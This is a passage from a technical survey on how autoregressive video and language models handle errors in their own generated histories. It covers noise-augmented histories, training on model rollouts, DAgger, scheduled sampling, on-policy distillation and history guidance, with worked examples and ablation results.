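Raising σ reduces the error and the useful signal in the history by the same factor, so too much noise harms the new frames. Zou and colleagues argue that the history should be at least as clean as the current block will be after its next denoising step, but that making it any cleaner passes on more error without a benefit. When a block goes from noise level 0.75 to 0.5, for example, its history should be at 0.5.

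To achieve this, HiAR takes every block of the video through the first denoising step, then every block through the second, and so on, whereas most models finish one block before starting the next. This order lets several processors work on different steps at once, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast.

Zou and colleagues compared three noise levels on 20-second videos. They measured drift by how quickly sharpness, colour saturation and other properties changed during a video.

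| Noise in the history | Quality (higher is better) | Smoothness of motion (higher is better) | Drift (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current block's level before the step | 0.799 | 0.978 | 0.184 |
| Current block's level after the step (HiAR) | 0.846 | 0.988 | 0.257 |
| None | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.355 |

The noisiest history gave the least drift but the worst quality. The model also has to be trained with the new order of steps. When Zou and colleagues used that order only at generation time, drift fell from 0.355 to 0.309, but quality fell from 0.829 to 0.767.

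Low drift can also be misleading, because an almost static video can't drift much. HiAR, like the earlier method Self Forcing, trains partly on its own outputs, which tends to produce videos with little motion. HiAR adds a loss to counteract this. Without that loss, its drift was even lower, at 0.218, but its motion score fell from 0.686 to 0.445.

*Self-Aligned Forcing* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) isolates the effect of noise by taking a model trained on clean histories and changing only the noise level of the history at generation time. With enough noise, the videos contained much more motion, but image quality dropped. The paper attributes the reduced drift, the extra motion and the loss of quality to the weaker constraint that a noisy history places on the next block.

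Self-Aligned Forcing changes how the model learns to store its history. A transformer stores earlier blocks as keys and values, vectors that later blocks use to retrieve information. Most methods that train on generated histories treat these vectors as fixed when they compute gradients, because tracing gradients back through every earlier block would take too much memory. As a result, the model learns to read a noisy history but not to store one in a form that later blocks can use. Self-Aligned Forcing gives all blocks the same noise level at each step, so the network can process them in one pass and the gradients can reach the stored history. It also keeps the first few blocks in the history without noise, as a fixed reference for the scene's appearance.

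The ablations support both changes. In 20-second videos, cutting off the gradients lowered the motion score from 64.1 to 51.3 and overall quality slightly, from 85.2 to 84.6. Removing the clean reference lowered the motion score to 6.9. The trade-off remained, however, because the version without gradients had slightly better image quality (72.6 compared with 71.8).

Noise may explain only a small part of Self-Aligned Forcing's lead over HiAR. On 100-second videos, Self-Aligned Forcing scored 85.0 for quality and HiAR scored 81.8, but a competing method that combines gradients with a clean history scored 84.6.

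The choice of noise level does matter when gradients reach the history. Wang and colleagues trained models with histories at random noise levels, at one fixed low level, at the current block's level, or at mixtures of these. Always using the current block's level gave the best quality, however they ran the model afterwards. This suggests a weakness of choosing noise levels independently, which is that training covers every combination of levels but includes few examples of each. Many samplers use a nearly clean history, but if levels are uniform between 0 and 1, four history frames will all be below 0.1 in only one training example in 10,000.

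In Self-Aligned Forcing, the noisy history can cause abrupt changes when the camera moves and new content enters the picture.

### Making the damage realistic

Random noise resembles only some of a model's errors. Suppose a history frame has 1,024 values and is too bright because each value is 0.1 too high. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 typically changes the frame's average by only about 0.01, so a network trained on such noise can still recover the average brightness accurately, and it will reproduce the shift as if it were real. Song and colleagues note more generally that partial noise hides fine detail and preserves coarse structure. Noise is therefore better suited to small local errors than to a gradual change of colour. Feng and colleagues' text decoder, also trained with random noise, had a similar problem.

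The reply is to let the model create the damage. Shen, Bahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Lyra 2.0*, do this in a system that turns a single image into a long walk through a 3D scene. In some training examples, they mix noise ε into the real history z₀, with a weight t between 0 and 0.5:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

The model then removes the noise in one step. It predicts v, the difference ε − z₀, and the result becomes the new history:

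new history = zₜ − t · v

A perfect prediction of v would restore z₀ exactly, so any remaining damage comes from the model's own error. For example, let z₀ = 0.6, ε = −0.4 and t = 0.5. Then zₜ is 0.1 and the correct v is −1. If the model predicts −0.8, the new history is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The model then trains to generate the correct next frames from this damaged history.

This adds one run of the network to a training step, whereas generating a realistic history would take about 35 runs. Without this self-augmentation, consistency of style between the first and last frames fell from 85.1 to 78.0, and accuracy in following the requested camera path fell from 63.9 to 53.9. Image quality without it was better on a score designed to match human judgements of single frames (47.9 compared with 43.4), but worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a counterpart of FVD for single images (55.2 compared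 with 51.3).

One denoising step still only roughly imitates a rollout. Its output tends towards the average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one, so its errors are mostly blur, and the history contains no errors that have built up over many blocks. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) separates errors that arise within a frame, which mainly affect fine detail, from errors passed from one frame to the next. To include both, it adds noise to a real clip and has the current model finish denoising it frame by frame, conditioning each frame on the damaged frames before it. This starts only once the model can generate passable video. The trained model still makes errors, but they settle at a nearly constant level during a rollout instead of compounding.

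Simulating errors separately for every training example takes a lot of computation, so *Robust Dreamer* (2026) stores the model's errors in an archive for reuse. It sorts them by their position in the rollout and the noise level at which they arose, because errors in later frames have had longer to accumulate and different noise levels produce different patterns. During training, it adds errors from the matching positions to real histories and keeps adding new ones to the archive.

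## Training on the model's own outputs

Noise and other artificial damage only approximate the errors a model makes. A more direct remedy is to train the model on histories it has generated, but then the data no longer show what should come next. If the corpus contains "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine" and the model samples "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the recorded continuation "which lies on the Seine" is false, and the corpus has no better one. Video has the same problem. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Rolling Forcing* that the denoising loss needs the true next frame for each history the model has generated, and no such frame exists. Methods for training on a model's own outputs differ mainly in what they use as a target instead.

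### Asking an expert

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gets the missing targets from a live expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. Record an expert and fit a policy to the recordings.
2. Run the policy and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of these situations.
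4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

Suppose the first policy lets a car drift towards the kerb. The expert labels those images with a turn back towards the lane. The second policy recovers from the kerb but may overshoot the centre line, and the expert labels those new images in the next round. Later policies keep the earlier skills because the old data stay in the training set. In early rounds, the expert can take the controls for some steps. Otherwise a poor first policy would fill the data with situations that later policies never reach.

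Ross and colleagues proved that if some policy in the class fits the combined data well, then after enough rounds at least one of the trained policies has a low error rate on the histories it produces itself. How much the remaining errors harm performance depends on whether the expert could recover from them. In a racing game, a car driven by a policy trained only on demonstrations kept falling off the track, and more demonstrations barely helped because the recorded laps were all alike. With DAgger, the car stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

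The method needs an expert who is available throughout training and can judge situations they did not cause. People can do this for a few thousand images of a road, but not for every token a language model writes.

### Keeping the recorded continuation

Scheduled sampling (Bengio et al., 2015) doesn't need an expert because it keeps the recorded next word as the target. At each position, the model receives the real previous word with probability ε and otherwise a word sampled from its own predictions. Training starts with ε = 1, which is teacher forcing, and gradually lowers ε.

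Huszár (2015) objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this objective is inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the distribution that minimises the loss is not the true one. Two-word sentences are enough to show why. Take the language with only "cat meows" and "dog barks", each with probability one half, and suppose that training has reached ε = 0.5. Of 200 training sentences, 100 keep their real first word, so 50 show "meows" after "cat". The other 100 get a first word from the model, which picks "cat" half the time whatever the sentence was. This gives 25 more cases of "meows" after "cat", but also 25 cases of "barks" after "cat". The model therefore learns the following:

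| Chance of keeping the real word (ε) | "meows" after "cat" | "barks" after "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 0 the model learns how common each word is at its position and ignores the history. Errors then cannot propagate, but half of its sentences are nonsense.

The objection matters less when something other than the history determines the output. A picture determines most of what its caption should contain, so the recorded word often remains a good target even when the caption has begun slightly differently. Similarly, in the speech experiment of Della Libera and colleagues, the noisy recording largely determines the clean one, which probably helped training without teacher forcing close most of the gap.

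Weather forecasting is another favourable case. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained GraphCast, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of 40 steps. They trained it first on single steps from real states, then for 11,000 more updates on its own rollouts, which they lengthened from 2 steps to 12. The loss compared every step with a historical record that combines measurements with a physical model. If the network puts a storm slightly too far east, the record still shows roughly where the storm should be six hours later, because similar states of the atmosphere develop similarly for a few days, whereas words such as "cat" and "dog" are not similar in this way.

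The recorded weather becomes a worse training target as the forecast departs from it. If a storm is equally likely to be in either of two places by day five, squared-error loss is lowest for a forecast with a half-strength storm in both. Training on longer rollouts therefore tends to improve late forecasts while making early ones somewhat worse, and it encourages blur.

In video, *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* keeps the recorded next frame as the target, but adds noise to each frame of the history and has the model restore it. More noise lets the history depart further from the recording. With no noise, this is teacher forcing. With almost pure noise, the model would invent a new history, and the recorded next frame would not follow from it. In the experiments, very weak noise let errors build up during the rollout, and very strong noise made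 the content drift away from the history, so the researchers mostly use intermediate levels.

The same paper compares three ways of damaging the history. The visual quality score was 61.9 with plain added noise, 62.5 when the model restored each frame separately, and 64.3 when it restored the frames in order, each from the already damaged frames before it. Temporal quality scores rose in the same order, from 87.2 to 90.5. This supports using damage that resembles the model's own errors.

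### Comparing whole clips

A training program can also do without a target for each frame and judge the finished clip. Huang, Li and colleagues introduced this approach for video diffusion in June 2025 under the name Self Forcing. The student model learns from a larger teacher that processes all the frames of a clip at once:

1. The student generates a five-second clip block by block, conditioning each block on its own earlier ones.
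2. The program adds noise to the finished clip at a random level.
3. The teacher estimates the score of real clips at this noisy clip, the direction in which they become more probable.
4. Another network, which trains continuously on the student's output, estimates the score of the student's clips.
5. The program adjusts the student to move its clip in the direction of the teacher's score minus the other network's score.

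This loss is called distribution matching distillation. Suppose each clip is described by one number, its average brightness, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0 for real clips and 0.5 for the student's. If we ignore the added noise, the score at brightness b is −b for real clips and −(b − 0.5) for the student's. The real score minus the student's is −0.5 at every b, so every clip pushes the student towards darker output. Once the two distributions match, the difference is zero. Training doesn't require the correct continuation of any particular faulty clip.

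An earlier system, CausVid, used the same loss but conditioned each generated block on real frames with noise added. *Causal Forcing++* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that blocks generated this way do not form a valid video when joined, so CausVid applied the loss to clips unlike those it would produce in use. In the paper's comparison, CausVid scored 81.3 on VBench and Self Forcing 83.7.

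Rollouts are practical here because distillation also cuts the number of denoising steps from about 50 to four. To save memory, Self Forcing computes gradients for only one randomly chosen denoising step.

The method depends on a teacher model, which can pass on unsuitable behavior. The self-resampling paper describes a video of someone pouring milk, made by LongLive, a related model that learned from five-second extracts. The level in the glass rises and then falls while the milk is still flowing. The paper attributes this to the teacher processing a whole clip at once, which lets later frames influence earlier ones, and to judging short extracts, which rewards appearance over cause and effect. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

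### Narrow distributions and bad histories

Distribution matching minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the data, the reverse of the one the log loss minimises. The log loss makes a model spread its probability widely, because it penalises giving low probability to anything that occurs in the data. The reverse divergence penalises the student for producing outputs that are improbable under the data, and the student can reduce this penalty by concentrating on the most typical outputs and leaving out rarer ones. This behaviour is called mode-seeking.

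Zhao and colleagues found that mode-seeking makes a video model more sensitive to a bad history. They trained their students on real histories before a final stage that used rollouts, and compared two methods for the earlier stage. One was distribution matching, which is mode-seeking. The other was consistency distillation, which trains a student to predict the same clean frame from neighbouring noise levels and, in their account, spreads probability more widely. After the earlier stage, the student trained with distribution matching produced sharper first frames, but its later frames deteriorated much faster, with severe camera shifts.

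Their explanation is intuitive rather than measured, but a small calculation shows how it could work. Let a frame be acceptable if some property lies between −1 and 1. Two models both centre their output on 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 0.4. A bad history then shifts both centres to 1.5:

| Model | Acceptable frames after a good history | Acceptable frames after a bad history |
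|---|---|---|
| Wide (standard deviation 1) | 68% | 30% |
| Narrow (standard deviation 0.4) | 99% | 11% |

The narrow model is better until its history contains errors. After that, almost everything it produces is also wrong, and these new errors make its next history worse.

Part of the difference remained after the final stage. On VisionReward, a score meant to reflect human preferences, students prepared with consistency distillation scored about 0.5 points higher whether they used one, two or four denoising steps (6.66 versus 6.11 with two steps). Since the final stage itself uses distribution matching, the result is mainly a reason not to combine a mode-seeking loss with real histories.

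### Beyond the trained length

Self Forcing trains on five-second rollouts, and drift returns in longer videos. Liu and colleagues measured the difference in image quality between the first and last five seconds of 30-second videos. The difference was 1.66 points for Self Forcing, 2.18 for CausVid, and 5.59 for SkyReels-V2, which trains on noisy histories and starts from the same base model.

Rolling Forcing, the method the paper proposes, reduced the difference to 0.01. It also trains on its own outputs, but it denoises several neighbouring blocks together, with more noise on the later ones, so it can still correct a block while working on the next. It keeps the first frames in the history permanently. Without those frames, the difference rose to 4.63, even though the model had trained on its own outputs. For long videos, the contents of the history can therefore matter as much as whether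 the model generated it during training.

Here too, low drift may partly reflect a lack of motion. In *Trajectory Forcing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested the same systems and measured a drift of 0.56 for Rolling Forcing and 2.21 for Self Forcing. Rolling Forcing also scored lower on their combined measure of temporal quality (82.0 compared with 85.4), a result they consider consistent with nearly static videos.

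Training on longer clips helps, but distillation requires a teacher that can evaluate them. The self-resampling method needs no teacher, and its model was trained on real clips of up to 15 seconds. In 15-second videos, its visual quality score fell from 64.7 in the first five seconds to 64.0 in the last five, while Self Forcing's fell from 67.1 to 63.0. Part of this advantage must come from the longer training clips.

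Some faults remain even within the trained length. Wang and colleagues point to reports of colour shift and blur in models trained on their own histories, and conclude that the mismatch between training and use is not the only cause of poor quality. This is to be expected, because training on rollouts can limit the growth of old errors but doesn't stop the model from adding a new error to every block.

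Wang and colleagues suggest that the model should not condition on finished blocks, because their fine detail may constrain a new block too early, while the model is still settling the rough layout. Their method saves the provisional versions produced while denoising the previous block. Early steps of the new block use a rough version, and later steps use a more refined one. This raised the VBench score from 84.2 to 85.2. Adding random noise to finished blocks instead lowered the score to between 83.9 and 84.0, so degrading the history does not help in itself. In 30-second videos, drift was 1.38, which was lower than for Self Forcing but still present.

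Self Forcing also treats finished blocks as fixed, so when an earlier block causes a fault in a later one, no gradient reaches the earlier block. After an ordinary rollout, *Connected Self Forcing* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recomputes a later block without treating its stored history as fixed, and passes the gradient directly back to the earlier block. Recomputing one connection between blocks at a time takes far less memory than keeping the whole rollout.

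Across three ways of preparing the student, the average of six quality scores in four-minute videos rose by 0.010 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Motion increased from 0.41 to 0.69 with one preparation but fell from 0.71 to 0.55 and from 0.55 to 0.50 with the other two. In those two cases, the quality gains may partly reflect the reduced motion.

### Teachers and rewards for language models

For text, a larger language model can play the part of DAgger's expert, because it can give probabilities for the next token after any history. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer y to a prompt, and the teacher processes the same tokens. The loss is

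loss = Σₜ KL( student(· | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities for the next token. Suppose the student writes "12 × 12 = 124". At the last number, the student gave "124" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so the loss pushes that probability down. The student also gets a target for the position after its mistake. If the teacher would continue with "Wait", the student learns to do the same. Solutions written by the teacher alone would rarely contain this mistake, so they would not show how to correct it.

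Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, but uses a reward in place of a target for each token. A program checks the final answer, and training makes every token of a successful attempt more likely. This needs no teacher, so the model can become better than any existing model. But a reward carries only a few bits of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, as Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the program gives a single verdict of right or wrong, while a teacher gives a set of probabilities for each token. And if all attempts at a problem fail, a right-or-wrong reward does not show which of them came closest.

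Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, compared training on the teacher's solutions with on-policy distillation, using Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. They tested the student on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, and gave it eight attempts at each problem. The student trained on the teacher's solutions answered correctly in 45 of the 240 attempts (18.8%), and the student trained with on-policy distillation did so in 79 (32.9%). On MATH500, an easier collection of problems, the scores were 69.0% and 79.2%.

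The two approaches can also work together. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a same-sized teacher that other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the student. On-policy distillation from this teacher raised the student's average score on five competitions from 29.6% to 42.0%.

### When the teacher is out of distribution

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on histories it generated itself, which can be unfamiliar to the teacher. They may contain odd phrasing and mistakes that the teacher would not make, and the teacher may then predict poorly what comes next. Researchers studied this problem closely in 2026.

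*Backtracking When It Strays* calls this problem reversed exposure bias. Its evidence is that the teacher gives the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does. This is weak evidence, because the same gap would appear even if the teacher's evaluations were perfect. Tokens sampled from any model have, on average, a higher log-probability under that model than under another.

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem more directly. They cut off a student's solutions partway, asked the teacher to finish them and checked the final answers. They also tried a remedy, which was to train the teacher on this very task before distillation. The program cuts the student's solutions at random points, the teacher continues, and reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the correct answer. The teacher is free to correct or abandon the student's reasoning. For a Qwen3-4B teacher and a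 base model of the same size as the student, average accuracy on the five competitions was:

| Share of the student's solution already written | Original teacher | Adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The student's accuracy is 12.5% in every row, because continuing its own unfinished solutions amounts to solving the problems from scratch. The original teacher is 48.5 points ahead of the student at the start of a solution but less than 10 points ahead near the end.

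Some decline is natural, since a long wrong solution makes a problem harder for any solver. But the adapted teacher still solves almost half the problems from the same unfinished solutions, so most of the original teacher's decline was avoidable. Zhang and colleagues did not try unfinished solutions from other sources, so the test does not show whether the difficulty comes from the student's style, its mistakes or the length of the text.

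Adapting the teacher to recover better also made it more effective at teaching the student. The student averaged 31.5% with the original teacher and 35.3% with the adapted one, even though adaptation had made the teacher worse at solving problems from scratch. Giving the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning on complete problems raised the student's score only to 32.0%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, ordinary distillation improved the student's score of 29.6% by only 0.6 points, while using an adapted teacher improved it by 3.7 points. For that pair, however, reinforcement learning on complete problems achieved most of the same benefit. The results come from single training runs, and the method needs problems whose answers a program can check.

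**Backtracking.** Wang and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and avoid having it continue from a badly flawed history. They score each step of the student's reasoning by the geometric mean of the probabilities the teacher gives the step's tokens. The student may continue until a step scores below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain and several continuations could be reasonable.

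Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.15, and the threshold is 0.2 at every step. The fourth step triggers an intervention, but the score fell most at the third. The teacher therefore continues from the end of the second step, where the reasoning was still sound. The training text contains all four of the student's steps, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's correction. The student learns to correct its own mistakes, although the teacher wrote the correction without those mistakes in its history.

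With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 34.2%, compared with 21.3% for training on the teacher's solutions. Without backtracking, accuracy was 30.8%, or 8 fewer correct attempts out of 240. In the comparison with on-policy distillation described above, backtracking scored 33.8% instead of 32.9%, or two more correct attempts. Its clearer advantage is that it needs less compute, because the teacher does not have to process new student text throughout training.

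**Prefix replay.** Liao and colleagues address the problem for agents, which use tools such as a search engine over several turns. They prove that the difference between the ideal training objective and the one a program actually uses is at most the sum, over turns, of two terms:

2B · (distance between the student's histories and the training histories) + (average teacher error on the training histories)

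B is the largest possible loss at one turn, and the distance is total variation. Training only on the student's histories makes the distance zero but may increase the teacher's error. Training only on the teacher's histories does the reverse.

For this trade-off, their method chooses the teacher's histories. It replays a recorded one, including the tool results, and the student writes only the next action. The teacher then gives a target for each token of that action. The student would probably have reached a similar history on its own after one turn, but not after ten, so the method trains more often on early turns. It chooses turn t with probability proportional to κᵗ, where κ is at most 1. With κ = 0.7 and five turns, 36% of training is on the first turn and 9% on the last. The researchers recommend a smaller κ when the student and teacher differ more.

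Tool results come from the recordings, so training makes no tool calls and each rollout is at least four times as fast. Accuracy matched ordinary on-policy distillation on search tasks and exceeded it in mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student. However, the teacher produced every earlier turn in the student's history. The student can therefore learn to correct a mistake within its current action, but it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes in earlier turns, such as a bad search.

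## Changing what the model sees at generation time

An operator can change a model's history, or how strongly the history affects the output, without retraining the model. For example, they can delete old turns, add noise to past frames, or run the model on several versions of the history and combine the predictions. These changes can remove useful information along with the errors.

### Splitting a strange history into familiar parts

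Song and colleagues developed *history guidance* for video models. At every denoising step, it runs the network on several versions of the history and adds up their effects on the score:

∇ log pₖ(G) + Σᵢ ωᵢ · [ ∇ log pₖ(G | Hᵢ) − ∇ log pₖ(G) ]

- G is the block of new frames at noise level k.
- Hᵢ is one version of the history, which can leave out some frames, add noise to them, or both.
- ωᵢ is the weight of that version.

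If the only version is the complete, clean history, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The Diffusion Forcing Transformer can supply all the scores.

Splitting a history helps when the whole is unusual but its parts are not. Song and colleagues tested this on video tours of homes. In the training videos, the camera rarely turned by more than 100° within a scene. In the test, the model received four frames spread over a wider turn and had to generate four frames between them. If the received frames are 50° apart, together they span 150°, which is outside the usual training range, but frames 1 to 3 and frames 2 to 4 each span only 100°.

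The sampler therefore computes a score from each group of three and gives both scores a weight of 2. The new frames also span a wide turn, so the sampler splits them into overlapping groups of three and averages the results where the groups overlap. With this method, the generated frames stayed close to the real ones even for turns above 140°, where standard models and guidance with the whole history failed. The test used at most 32 scenes for each ten-degree range.

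Combining a long history with a short one can also help. In a collection of Minecraft videos, the player often returns to places seen much earlier, so good predictions need a long memory. But when the model always used the last 25 frames, its later frames became blurry. Averaging the scores given the last 25 frames with those given the last 4 lowered the Fréchet Video Distance from 97.63 to 79.19 on 125-frame videos.

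The same idea let a policy both keep track of its plan and react to changes in the task where a robot arm swaps an apple and an orange. The training data contained 300 complete, undisturbed swaps and 300 short clips of the arm grasping again after it had missed a fruit. No recording showed a complete swap that included a second grasp. During the test, a person moved the fruit while the robot was working. A policy with the full history kept track of the plan but often reached for where the fruit had been in the demonstrations, closed its gripper on nothing and carried on. Policies with short histories reacted to the fruit's new position but lost track of the plan.

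Song and colleagues weighted the full history at 0.2, and the last frame and the last four frames at 0.45 each. The combined policy succeeded in 83% of trials, while none of the separate policies could do the task reliably. When the person knocked the fruit out of the closing gripper, success fell to 28%.

In the Minecraft and robot tests, the researchers left out the unconditional score, so the formula became roughly an average of several predictions. An average of predictions can be more accurate than any one of them if they fail in different situations. Suppose four estimates are each wrong by 1 in a different quarter of cases and exact in the rest. Each has an average squared error of 0.25. Their mean is always wrong by 0.25, so its squared error is 0.0625.

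*Compression Forcing* (2026) extends history guidance to compressed histories, where the versions differ in how much detail they keep.

### Frozen pictures and long rollouts

Strong guidance can freeze a video, because copying the last frame is an easy way to stay consistent with the history. To prevent this, Song and colleagues' fractional history guidance keeps the clean history at weight 1 and applies the extra guidance with a noisy copy. Noise hides weak signals first, and in natural images fine detail is weaker than coarse structure. If a coarse feature has variance 4, a fine one has variance 0.04 and the noise has variance 0.36, the best estimate keeps 92% of the coarse feature's noisy value but only 10% of the fine one's. The extra guidance therefore constrains the layout of the scene and leaves details free to move.

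On 64-frame videos of human actions, the best setting of ordinary history guidance lowered the Fréchet Video Distance from 208.0 to 181.6, and the noisy copy lowered it to 170.4.

Song and colleagues also generated an 862-frame tour of a house from a single image. The model first generated 124 widely spaced frames in a rollout, then filled in six more between each neighbouring pair. A user chose the camera's direction after each round, and the sampler labelled finished frames as slightly noisy. In a simpler comparison, with the camera moving straight ahead and no filling-in, a standard model broke down after about 30 frames, while the guided one was still stable at 72.

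Two later tests found that history guidance made drift worse. In *BAgger*, Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) generated 50-second videos and measured drift as the image quality of the first fifth minus the average over the whole video. Guidance with a scale of 1.2 raised drift from 7.34 to 14.56 and lowered the motion score from 81 to 59. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) used the same scale on another model, where drift rose from 11.27 to 20.55 and the videos almost stopped moving. Both groups were comparing guidance with their own methods, but they reached the same result on different models. Po and colleagues explain that guidance keeps new frames consistent with a history that has already drifted.

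A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let a pixel vary around 0 with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between one block and the next. Without guidance, the model multiplies an inherited error by L = 0.9. If the sampler draws exactly from the guided distribution, the factor becomes

L = 0.9ω / (1 + 0.81 · (ω − 1))

At ω = 1.2 this is 0.93, so the total error levels off at about 14 times the new error per block instead of 10 times. At ω = 3 it is 1.03, and errors grow without limit. Guidance can still improve short videos if it reduces the new error in each block by more than it raises L, which would reconcile these tests with the gains on 64 frames. The long tours by Song and colleagues show that stable rollouts are possible, but without a reported drift score they don't show how much guidance contributed.

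### When adding scores is exact

Let A and B be two pieces of the history. If A and B are independent once the new frames G are known, Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(G | A, B) = ∇ log p(G | A) + ∇ log p(G | B) − ∇ log p(G)

This is history guidance with both weights equal to 1. Pieces of a video rarely meet the condition. In the camera test, the two groups share two of their three frames, so the sum counts the evidence from those frames twice.

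Suppose a new pixel has mean 0 and variance 1, and one earlier frame shows its value with an error of variance 1. If that frame shows 1, the correct prediction is 0.5 with variance 0.5. If A and B are both this same frame, the formula predicts 0.67 with variance 0.33, so the mean is too close to the frame's value and the variance is too small.

Noise adds a further difficulty. Even if A and B are independent given the clean frames, they may be dependent given the noisy frames that the sampler works with. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, give a condition under which adding scores works at every noise level. It concerns a background distribution, such as pictures of an empty scene, and several others that each change it in one way:

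- The pixels divide into separate groups, one for each change and one for everything that stays the same.
- In the background distribution, the groups are independent of one another.
- Each of the other distributions alters only its own group, independently of the rest.

The sampler then starts from the background score and adds the difference that each change makes. The result combines all the changes correctly, even if no training image contains them all. In the paper's example, every training image shows one object, and the combined scores produce scenes with several. The method worked for a few objects and got worse as the number rose to nine, partly because objects overlap and cast shadows on each other. Replacing the empty background with pictures of one object at a random position broke the independence condition, and the sampler then often produced images with no objects.

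Two pieces of a video's history usually affect the same pixels, so the condition could hold only for more abstract features. The robot task may come close to meeting it, since the full history determines which slot the arm should go to and the latest frame shows where in the slot the fruit is. Bradley and colleagues prove that the sum still defines the right distribution if the condition holds after some smooth, invertible transformation of the pixels, but the usual sampler may fail to draw from that distribution. For example, Bradley and colleagues could combine yellow objects with blue ones but not with red ones.

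### When the combined target is unfamiliar

Adding scores can also fail because the network's scores are wrong. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) separates this *estimation error* from the *approximation error* that remains even with perfect scores. Approximation error arises because combining distributions and then adding noise generally gives a different score from adding noise to each distribution and then combining their scores. For example, combining two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 0.1 and 10, weighted equally, should produce a variance of about 0.2, but a deterministic sampler that adds their noisy scores produces 1.

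Estimation error is largest where the network had little training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on points in a plane from three distributions. One was wide horizontally, another vertically, and the third, the background, was narrow in both directions. The correct combination is wide in both directions, so (3, 3) is a typical point. But in every training distribution, that point is three standard deviations from the mean in at least one direction. In a second version, the background was wide and the correct combination was narrow, so the training data covered the combination well.

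Both versions satisfy Bradley and colleagues' condition, so there was no approximation error. The researchers also tried a standard correction for approximation error, which runs many samples in parallel and repeatedly copies those with the highest weights. The table gives the distance between the generated points and the correct distribution, with 10,000 training points and, for the correction, 256 parallel samples:

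| Target | Exact scores | Learned scores | Learned scores with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered by the training data | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Outside the training data | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |

If the scores were exact, all samples would get equal weights and the correction would change nothing. Any differences in weight under learned scores therefore come only from the network's errors, so the correction selects the samples with the wrong features.

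The researchers saw a similar pattern in pictures of rooms. When couches and paintings rarely appeared together in training, the combined scores often produced images with only one of them. Couches and coffee tables, which compete for floor space, never appeared together in the samples shown, and the images were badly warped. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in such settings, no method that changes only the sampling can efficiently produce the right combination. They limit this conjecture to models whose architecture and training were not designed for composition.

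The Minecraft and robot results are consistent with this because the next frame in those tasks looks ordinary, and only its pairing with that particular history is new. The network therefore computes each score near familiar frames. The weights also matter. Averaging two scores with independent errors of equal size reduces the error by 29%.

The camera test is harder to reconcile, because its new frames together span a turn that the training data barely cover. Its weights are 2 for each of the two pieces and −3 for the unconditional score. These weights would multiply independent errors by 4.1, but because they add up to 1, they would not enlarge an error shared by all three scores. Scores from the same network probably share some of their errors. The test contradicts a broad reading of the conjecture, that changing the sampler can never reach unfamiliar combinations, but not necessarily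 the conjecture itself. Song and colleagues' model had trained on partly hidden clips, and their sampler also split the new frames, so that every run of the network had a more familiar input. Soiffer and colleagues tested neither this kind of training nor splitting the new frames.

### Clean Forcing

History guidance does not correct the model's response to a damaged history. Clean Forcing, which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, measures that response directly and trains a small add-on to cancel it, while the original weights stay frozen. The measurement has three steps:

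1. Take a block from a drifted rollout and add noise to it.
2. Run the model on this noisy block twice, once with the generated history and once with a clean one, and record the difference Δ between the two predictions.
3. Repeat this with different random noise.

Since the noisy block is the same in both runs, only the history can cause the difference. The systematic share of the difference is

‖average Δ‖² / (‖average Δ‖² + variance of Δ)

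If the difference at some pixel is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three repetitions, its average is 1 and variance 0.027, so the systematic share is 97%. If the difference is +1 and −1 equally often, the share is 0. Wang and colleagues measured shares of 89% to 99% in three video models across all noise levels. Drift in these models is therefore mostly a repeatable bias, which is poorly approximated by the kind of random noise used in training.

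The share describes repetitions with the same two histories, so it doesn't show that a correction learned on one video will work on another. To find out, the researchers trained an add-on with 5.9 million parameters, 0.4% of the model's size, to minimise

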